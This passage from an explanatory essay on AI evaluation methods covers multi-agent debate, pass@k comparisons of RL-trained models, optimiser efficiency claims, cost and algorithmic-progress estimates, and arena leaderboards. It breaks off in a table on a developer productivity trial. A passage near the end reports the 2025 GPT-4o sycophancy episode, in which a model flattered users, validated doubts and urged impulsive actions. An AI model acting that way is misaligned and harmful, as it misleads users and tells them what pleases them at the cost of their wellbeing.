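| Vote over 30 answers, almost the same tokens as the debate | 1.0% |
| Vote over five answers | 7.7% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages from unrelated puzzles | 24.8% |
| Picking at random | 25% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

The debate clearly beat a vote that used nearly the same compute, but it still did worse than picking at random. Voting did badly because most agents favored the same wrong candidate, so adding votes made that candidate more likely to win. The debate did little better because the agents rarely shared what they knew. All the agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of the puzzles. Messages copied from other puzzles worked better than real ones, perhaps because they didn't repeat the case for the wrong candidate. One agent with all the evidence solved nearly every puzzle in a single call, so a team makes sense here only if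 the evidence can't all go to one agent.

Tasks with tools are a more practical case. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the prompts and tools the same and gave a single agent and a whole team the same maximum number of iterations, so the single agent got more turns than each team member.

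On financial analysis, the average score rose 80.8%, from 0.349 for a single agent to 0.631 for a team with a coordinator. The team could search news and company filings at the same time and combine the results, while a single agent had to search them in turn. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, all the team designs did worse than a single agent. With the worst design, in which agents worked without communicating, the score fell 70%, from 0.568 to 0.170. Making an object in the game often takes only three steps, each depending on the one before. Teams divided those steps into separate jobs, such as checking an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up their compute budget on messages.

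Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold is an average over these tasks, and the two programming benchmarks contributed only 20 problems per configuration. Their statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance on data it wasn't fitted to, but it picked the best design in 87% of new configurations, so it is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting how well that design will perform.

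The financial result shows that coordinated teams did better than a single agent under the same limit on iterations. It doesn't establish a gain at equal cost, because the teams had a measured overhead of 285% compared with a single agent. An analyst in a hurry may still prefer the team, but someone paying by the token would first want to see how a single agent performs with a much larger budget.

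### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Matching the number of attempts also helps show what training has changed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. On a single attempt, the trained model usually scores much higher than the base model it started from. It may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be more likely to find solutions that the base model already found occasionally.

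Giving both models the same number of attempts, k, helps to tell these apart. In an invented test of 100 problems, the base model solves 90 of them on 5% of attempts and never solves the other ten. After training, the model solves 70 problems on 70% of attempts and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 49% and the base model 4.5%. But the base model's pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, keeps rising and overtakes the trained model's at 30 attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 90 problems and the trained model 70.

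Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that others had trained on mathematics using reinforcement learning, and ran similar comparisons on code and questions about images. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that this kind of training makes success more frequent without adding new reasoning, and often leaves the model able to solve fewer problems.

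Critics object that some of the base models' successes at large k are lucky guesses. Given enough attempts, even a flawed method will probably produce the right number once. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On such problems from GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain all of the successes. The results on code are further evidence, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

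*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies with a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. It confirms that the base model catches up on the usual measure. But manual checks of many cases showed that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The trained model scored well on the stricter measure, though training brought no improvement on Minerva.

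The judge in that study was a model with 8 billion parameters, and small judges tend to accept flawed proofs, which inflates the results more as k grows. The researchers had the judge check each solution several times. The trained model's scores stayed high even when a solution counted only if it passed every check, but the judge could have made the same mistake each time.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem only if the model answers it correctly in at least a chosen share of its attempts. With a threshold of 50%, the trained model in the invented example covers 70 problems and the base model covers none. This measure excludes most lucky guesses, but also the sound solutions that a model finds one time in twenty, which are the ones in dispute.

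Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a capability. If a capability is something a system can *reliably* do, then training that raises a success rate from 5% to 70% adds one, even if the base model could already find every solution some of the time. The narrower claim that training produces solutions the base model could never find is much harder to establish, and success on a single attempt is poor evidence for it.

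*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that during training, a model mainly loses the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only rarely. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and training samples eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail. Training can then settle on a common wrong approach before sampling the rare right one. On this account, the lost coverage results from current training methods, and better ones might avoid it.

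*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports one such method. It uses repeated sampling to find problems near or beyond the model's limit, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, so a process that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. But Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger teacher can do this without reinforcement learning. Attributing the gain to reinforcement learning would require a comparison with a model that received the same guidance but no reinforcement learning.

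## Claims that a method is more efficient

An efficiency claim is about how much less a method needs to get the same result, whereas a comparison at equal compute shows which method gets the better result from the same resources. An efficiency claim is incomplete without the resource saved, the result held fixed and the baseline. Boppana and colleagues gave all three when they found that ending reasoning traces early saved tokens compared with the full trace, while accuracy stayed about the same. A developer who says only that a new training method is "40% more efficient" has given none of them. The saving could be in training text, arithmetic operations, hours or money, and the baseline could be the best existing method or a badly tuned version of it.

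### The compute multiplier

Researchers often express a saving as a compute multiplier, which is the compute the baseline needs to reach a result divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same result. If the baseline needs 140 units and the new method needs 100, the multiplier is 1.4 and the saving is 29%.

For language models, the result held fixed is usually a value of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. Suppose that after C units of compute the two methods reach these losses:

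baseline: 2 + 1/√C

new method: 2.1 + 0.5/√C

The baseline reaches a loss of 2.5 when 1/√C = 0.5, so C = 4. The new method reaches it when 0.5/√C = 0.4, so C is about 1.56, and the multiplier is 4/1.56 = 2.56. Other target losses give very different multipliers.

| Target loss | Baseline compute | New method's compute | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.56 | 2.56 |
| 2.25 | 16 | 11.1 | 1.44 |
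| 2.2 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 2.15 | 44.4 | 100 | 0.44 |
| 2.1 | 100 | Never reaches it | None |

The new method learns quickly at first but levels off at a higher loss. A developer who stopped at a loss of 2.5 could truthfully report a 2.6-fold gain, but reaching 2.15 would take more than twice as much compute with the new method as with the old one. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that a method that reaches one level of quality twice as fast is not necessarily faster at reaching a slightly higher one. One of their image models improved faster at first but ended up worse when trained with a lower weight decay, the setting that controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero.

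### Eleven optimisers and a weak baseline

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, scales the adjustment to each weight separately. Muon and other matrix-based optimisers treat a layer's weights as a grid of numbers and transform the adjustments to the whole grid at once.

Published papers had claimed that newer optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, and found that much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from a recipe published with GPT-3. Changing only the recipe's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, made a model with 100 million parameters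 train up to twice as fast, so tuning AdamW could produce as large a speedup as those claimed for the new optimisers.

The researchers therefore tuned every optimiser in the same way. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then tuned only the settings that mattered most for six more. A full search would have taken too much compute for the largest models, which had 1.2 billion parameters, so they predicted good settings with a formula fitted to the 12 smaller cases.

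To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size,

loss = αD^(−B) + β,

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. If Muon reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3. The resource is training tokens, and the result held fixed is the loss on a standard collection of web text at the end of training. Comparing unfinished runs can pick the wrong winner, because the optimisers' loss curves may cross several times as the learning rate falls.

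No optimiser tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The matrix-based ones were about 1.3 times as fast for models of up to 520 million parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, their lower loss didn't produce better benchmark scores. With the most training data, AdamW averaged 67.15 over ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98.

### Why another study found a larger gain

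*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon and two other matrix-based optimisers kept a compute multiplier of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had the same widths and depths as those of Wen and colleagues. The researchers tuned each optimiser extensively on the smallest model, then used mathematical rules to calculate the learning rate and weight decay for the larger ones. To check the rules, they doubled and halved these settings on the larger models, and no change improved the result.

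Differences in how the two studies chose settings for large models may explain much of the disagreement. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. Wen and colleagues instead predicted settings with a fitted formula, but at 1.2 billion parameters they checked its predictions with a full search only for AdamW. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, they would have underestimated Muon's speedup. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the studies also used different training text.

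The two studies also used different batch sizes (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment). Qiu and colleagues used about 0.12 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. This difference is unlikely to explain why Qiu and colleagues found a larger gain, because matrix-based optimisers tend to benefit from larger batches.

A very small error in the loss can produce a disagreement this large. Qiu and colleagues note that loss can fall so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in the compute needed. By the same relation, multipliers of 1.1 and 1.4 correspond to losses only about 1.2% apart.

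Neither study shows what would happen at the scale of today's leading models. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, while Qiu and colleagues' results show no decline in Muon's advantage up to 1.4 billion. Developers have used Muon to train trillion-parameter models. This shows that it works at that scale, but measuring the saving would require training a comparable model with well-tuned AdamW.

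### Later tests and other resources

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) used the first study's setup to test a version of Muon that fixes the size of weight matrices instead of using weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version had a speedup of 20–30%, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and the gap grew with longer training. The 1.1 figure was therefore not a limit for all matrix-based methods. At 8 billion parameters, the new version finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, which was one of the first study's main criticisms of earlier work.

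Both original studies assumed that a good implementation adds little running time to matrix-based optimisers. If an optimiser needs fewer tokens but takes longer over each one, then

time multiplier = token multiplier ÷ relative time per token.

If a method takes 10% more time per token, a token multiplier of 1.4 becomes a time multiplier of 1.27, and a token multiplier of 1.1 becomes a time multiplier of 1, so it saves no time.

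*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image models. When both optimisers trained on the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. When both trained for the same amount of time, Muon still had the lower loss on images, but AdamW had the lower loss on language because Muon's own calculations took up more than half the training time. The study used a reference implementation of Muon, so a faster one could change the result, and it didn't cover large-scale training. In *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026), Muon processed images at 77% of AdamW's speed on one data set and 90% on another. For the two to reach the same performance in the same time, AdamW would have to need 1.3 times as many images as Muon on the first data set and 1.11 times as many on the second.

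The same optimiser can save memory and be harder to tune. Muon stores one running record of past adjustments, while Adam, the method AdamW is based on, stores two, so Muon needs half as much memory for these records, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). But if a user tries only one setting, drawn at random from the study's list for each optimiser, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* reports an expected shortfall from the best setting of 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. However, Qiu and colleagues, who had a good rule for choosing settings, found Muon the easiest to tune.

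An efficiency multiplier also depends on which result is held fixed. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon reached a clearly lower loss than AdamW after the main phase of training in models with 60 million parameters. But after fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a task, the better optimiser depended on how much data the main phase had used. A multiplier measured on the loss before fine-tuning may therefore not apply to the fine-tuned model.

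Weak baselines are a problem outside optimiser research too. Some researchers first train language models on artificial data, such as long strings of matched brackets, hoping this will help the models learn language. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a reported 5.4% improvement in perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) from this method. They then changed the random starting values of some weights. Both the model trained with this method and the baseline improved, but the baseline improved more, which closed the gap.

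The method helped when it received extra compute and the models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. When a fixed amount of compute was split between artificial data and ordinary text, the method never beat training on ordinary text alone. At best, then, it makes better use of a small supply of text but requires more compute.

### When cost measures disagree

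Even for a finished model, efficiency can be measured by the number of parameters, which determines much of the memory the model needs, by the number of arithmetic operations it performs, or by its speed on particular hardware. Dehghani and colleagues show that these measures can rank the same models differently.

One example is an image model called ViT-Base, which cuts each picture into square patches. With patches 8 pixels wide, it has 86.5 million parameters, uses 78.5 billion operations per image and takes 7.17 milliseconds. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has 95.3 million parameters but uses only 0.93 billion operations and takes 0.11 milliseconds. The first version is slightly more efficient by parameter count, but it takes about 65 times as long. These figures don't measure accuracy, which may differ between the two versions.

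Different measures of efficiency also give conflicting results for language models. A Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in successive layers, so it looks much more efficient by parameter count than by number of operations. A Switch Transformer has many groups of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token, so it looks inefficient by parameter count and efficient by number of operations.

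A model that uses fewer operations isn't necessarily faster. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) found in *The Framework Tax* that when a model handles small inputs, the graphics processor often spends much of its time waiting for software to send the next instruction. For this reason, Funnel Transformer was slower than the language model BERT, even though it uses fewer operations. Making BERT's layers wider, which adds operations, didn't change its running time for small batches.

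Token counts can mislead about which change would save the most money. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down what coding agents spend at the list prices of the Kimi K3 model. In the low-effort setting, 89.9% of the tokens were cached input, which is text that the service had already processed and charged less to read again. Output made up only 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost. Halving the cached input would reduce the token count by 45% and the bill by 13%, while halving the output would reduce the token count by less than 2% and the bill by 27%.

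### The price of a token and the price of a task

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per completed task, because newer models often write more. Suppose an old model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, while its successor costs 25 cents per million and uses 20,000. The price per token has fallen by three quarters, but the cost of answering the question has risen from 0.2 cents to 0.5 cents.

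*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this by multiplying the number of tokens that models used on a benchmark by the price per token. It covered science questions, competition mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models with the best available combinations of price and performance, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for programming is the least certain, with only 21 data points. The rate also depended on the score. On the science questions (GPQA Diamond), the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

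Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. Buyers pay less for last year's performance, but developers use more computing power to reach new levels. About half of the improvement in GPQA Diamond scores over time was associated with higher spending per run.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how prices changed across the whole market for text and code models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell by about 7% a year, while the price per token at a constant level of capability fell by about 40% (95% interval: 10% to 59%). New models entered at prices similar to those of older ones but were more capable, and tracking each model's own price misses this improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger fall, but they covered a different period and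 followed the models with the best value rather than the whole market.

The 40% also depends on a numerical scale of models' capabilities, because estimating efficiency requires knowing how far apart two models are, not only which is better. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed possible signs of contamination, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the yearly fall shrank from 59% to 32% in the version of the index that takes capability scores at face value.

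Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task fell, because the index rose or fell depending on the period and the length of the window used to calculate it.

| Series | Estimated yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All months together, from April 2025 | Up 36% | Down 46% to up 326% |
| 7-month windows, from September 2025 | Up 120% | Down 15% to up 475% |
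| 13-month windows, from March 2026 | Down 38% | Down 77% to up 86% |

All three series end in July 2026, and all three intervals are consistent with no change. Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, so the series can't show whether a model's token use changed over time. Zhu has since withdrawn the price-per-task result reported in the paper's first version.

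In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on this frontier of cheapest options, so they can't confirm or refute Epoch's estimate. A customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months may see prices fall at something like Epoch's rate, but one who stays with the same model probably won't.

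### Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time, through better methods, in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, uses more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the training compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor between 64 and 1.5.

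Other estimates cluster near the middle of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the eight-month figure alongside a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 3. These figures agree less than they seem to, because the last one is about the cost of *running* models. Gundlach and colleagues took the fall in prices for openly available models and divided it by the fall in hardware prices. They assume that competition keeps the prices of open models close to their cost, so their estimate would count any remaining change in profit margins as algorithmic progress.

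*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. It takes models that reached some capability level with less training compute than any earlier model, fits a trend for each level, and combines the trends using subjective weights. Comments on the LessWrong version discuss the effect of outlying models and note that three capability levels without them still give factors of about 16 to 26.

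| Source | Resource | Result held fixed | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute | Performance at predicting text | 2.8 (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open models, adjusted for hardware | Benchmark score | About 3 |
| MIRI | Training compute of the cheapest model so far | Score on a combined index | About 60 |

Part of the difference may come from distillation, where a small developer trains a model on the answers of a much larger one. The larger model's training compute doesn't appear in the smaller model's total. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* raises this concern about its own estimate of about 4 times a year, which is based on successive Qwen models with similar compute and has data points ranging from about 1 to 10. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also found estimates of several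 times a year for the main phase of training, but advises against trusting the specific numbers much because the error bars are so wide.

The catch-up rate is appropriate for predicting how soon a small developer could match last year's best model, even if the rate includes the benefit of distillation. It would be misleading for predicting how far the best models could advance on a fixed compute budget, because their developers have no stronger model to distill.

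## What human preferences and impressions show

A test score or an efficiency multiplier needs something a program can measure, such as a loss or a match with an answer key. Wedding speeches have no answer key, so to find out which of two models writes better ones, a tester can show people a speech from each and ask which they prefer. Public websites called arenas do this on a large scale, with all kinds of requests.

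### From votes to a ranking

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena of the same name run by the French government. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model or declares a tie, and learns the models' names only after voting. Hiding the names keeps people from voting for a model because they like its brand. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes.

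An arena could rank models by the share of votes they win, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would then rank too high. Most arenas instead use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each competitor one strength score. If R_A and R_B are the scores of A and B on the usual scale, the chance that A wins a vote against B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If model A leads model B by 50 points, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%, of the votes between them. With a 400-point lead, A should win ten votes for each one it loses. To rank the models, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

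Small leads take many votes to establish. It takes about 190 head-to-head votes between two models to distinguish a 57% share from an even split at the usual 95% level. A lead of ten rating points corresponds to a 51.4% share, which takes about 4,600 votes to distinguish from an even split.

The formula also predicts votes between models that have never been compared directly. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A leads B by 100 points and C by 200, so it should beat C 76% of the time. Voters' preferences may not follow this rule. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the three models get equal scores, which would mislead anyone choosing between two of them.

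### What a lead establishes

When people vote between models' answers to their own requests, a clear lead shows that they tended to prefer one model's answers. This is useful because they know what they wanted. But a vote doesn't record whether the chosen answer was accurate. Someone who asked about a notice period, for example, may have preferred the answer that sounded more certain, even if it was wrong.

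A lead also doesn't show that every group of users has the same preference. Suppose students cast 60% of the votes and prefer model A 70% of the time, while lawyers cast the other 40% and prefer model B 70% of the time. A wins 54% of all votes and leads by about 28 rating points, but a law firm should choose B. If lawyers cast 60% of the votes instead, B would lead by about 28 points, even though neither model had changed.

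Little is known about who votes on compar:IA, because the site doesn't require an account. Science, technology and education make up about 32% of its requests, which Termignon and colleagues think may reflect heavy use in schools. They expected a national digital-skills programme to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026, and that change in voters could by itself shift the ranking. They describe positions in the ranking as indicative, not definitive.

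### Whether style is a bias or part of quality

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for features of an answer's style that predict votes. They analysed about 137,000 French votes from compar:IA, excluding ties, across 116 models. For each vote, they reconstructed the text on the screen at the time. They then added the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to examine how style was related to winning after allowing for which models had written the answers.

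Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. An answer's odds of winning were 11.0% higher when it had more bold text than the other answer by one standard deviation (a measure of how much such differences usually vary), and 16.8% higher when its vocabulary was more varied by the same measure. In an otherwise even contest, these increases would raise its share of votes from 50% to about 53% and 54% respectively, or by 18 and 27 points on the arena scale.

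Longer answers also tended to win, but they usually contain more bold text and lists, and the data can't cleanly separate the effects of these features. Analyzed alone, bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 19.0% when the analysis included other formatting, and fell further when it included length and language. Readability scores added little.

These small effects add up for a model that formats nearly every answer heavily. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

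The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one, because a statistical adjustment for bold text removes its effect on votes both when it makes an answer more useful and when it makes a bad answer more appealing. Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn. One answer opens with a bold line telling her to hold it under cool running water, and another gives the same advice in its fourth sentence. The bold line helps her find what she needs, so her preference for that answer is a response to its quality. If the bold line gave wrong advice, the same formatting could win a vote that the answer didn't deserve.

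If style were mainly a bias, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to measures of capability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such benchmarks. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the broadest, Epoch AI's capabilities index. The correlation was 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting slightly reduced agreement with all seven benchmarks, though chance could explain each difference. Each comparison covered between 10 and 38 models, and Epoch's index didn't include GPT-5.3, one of the models that moved most. The comparisons therefore don't rule out a bias, but they don't support the idea that adjustment reveals which models are more capable.

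In votes after a single exchange, more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 3.1% in longer conversations. The figure for vocabulary barely changed. Perhaps voters rely less on formatting once they have seen more of what a model can do. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different needs.

Researchers could test whether formatting itself wins votes by showing voters the same answer with and without bold text. They would still need to test what readers understood to determine whether any extra votes were deserved. Until someone does that, it makes sense to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, as the study recommends. Zilinskas also helped write the paper that introduced compar:IA, so the recommendation is partly advice to his own project.

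### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used records of about 2 million votes to audit 243 models from 42 developers on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), the best-known site of this kind. It found that some developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and have only the score of their chosen version published. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

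Picking the highest of many scores favours versions that were lucky. If 27 equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity. It also objected to a claim that private testing can add more than 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. This estimate is plausible for the effect of luck alone. If each version had 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the top scorer among 50 equally good versions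 would be rated about 14 points too high.

New votes remove the luck, but the developer still benefits from having chosen the version that arena voters like most. Arena considers this good because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Other users benefit only if they want the same things as arena voters and get the version that was tested, which Singh and colleagues say is not guaranteed.

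Developers can also learn from the prompts and votes that their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. By their estimate, fully open-source models received another 8.9%, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%. Arena complained that a figure of 8.8% for open models was far too low and gave 40.9%. That is close to the paper's total, and the 8.8% is close to its share for fully open-source models alone. Arena says the big companies have large shares because it shows the best models more often, to improve the experience for users.

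Singh and colleagues tested whether training on arena data helps by raising its share of a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge, so the increase doesn't measure a gain in human votes. The result does show that arena data can improve a model's performance on questions like the arena's.

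Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has entered models in the arena, as the paper discloses, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena did promise that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Why a score depends on the other models

Even when an arena treats every developer alike, its ranking formula has a weakness. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leaderboard Hacking* that a Bradley–Terry ranking in effect orders models by their average success against the others, so a model's position depends on which others are present. Suppose model A wins 52% of its votes against model B, but A wins only 60% against a third model, C, while B wins 80% against C. With all three in the ranking and equally many votes for each pair,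 B averages 64% and A averages 56%, so B ranks first, but A ranks first if C is removed.

In public data from Arena, including or excluding one family of models moved other models by one to four places in the ranking. Some of these shifts were no larger than those caused by removing the same number of votes at random.

This dependence is one reason dishonest participants can manipulate a ranking. Fleisig and colleagues simulated several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. Each kind raised some models by up to 15 or 20 places. A combination raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models rose more than ten. The researchers didn't test this on a live site. They found that the amount of manipulation needed to move a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so it would be much harder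 to move than the simulated one.

### Approval without correctness

Honest voters can still reward wrong answers if they can't check the work. Like model graders, they may accept more wrong answers when the mistakes sound plausible. If voters approve every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time gets 72% approval. Approval would rise to 84% if accuracy rose to 77%, or if accuracy stayed the same but voters accepted 60% of the wrong answers. To tell which happened, somebody who can check the answers has to grade a sample, as project maintainers did for AI-written patches.

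An experiment with images shows that raters may reward something they weren't asked to judge. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. Participants believed that an AI system had made all the pictures, but half were real photographs. One group ranked the faces by image fidelity or quality and the other by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, participants rated how attractive each face was.

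Participants compared only real photographs, which kept differences in image quality small. They still tended to rank the more attractive face higher, even when asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018), though the effect was weaker than when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. The researchers then used the rankings to simulate an arena that matched attractive AI-generated faces against less attractive real ones. Under the fidelity instruction, the AI-generated faces finished about 117 points ahead, equivalent to winning 66% of votes.

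Ranking a face highly may have led some participants to rate it as more attractive afterwards. The study was also small and limited to faces, so we can't use it to estimate how often people approve of wrong answers in text. It does show that factors other than quality can influence raters even when they are told to judge quality.

OpenAI had a related problem with text. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it much too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

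In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially thought that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model too agreeable. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Some testers had noticed before the release that the model seemed slightly "off". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users.

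Those tests may have accurately measured whether people liked the answers when they read them, but they couldn't show whether people would still be glad of the advice a week later. Since OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. It also isn't direct evidence about accuracy, only about agreeableness, although a model that validates whatever a user believes will sometimes validate a mistake.

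### Feeling faster and working slower

People can also be wrong about what a tool does for their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen software developers provided 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

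The developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

A developer who finishes a task with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. Random assignment replaces that guess with a comparison between similar groups of tasks. The developers in the trial also reported their own times, but they did so task by task and didn't have to judge AI's effect. The researchers recorded screens to check whether the developers followed the rules.

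The result applies to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with tools from early 2025. For a follow-up, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools from August 2025.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, first trial | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast, first trial | −38% | |
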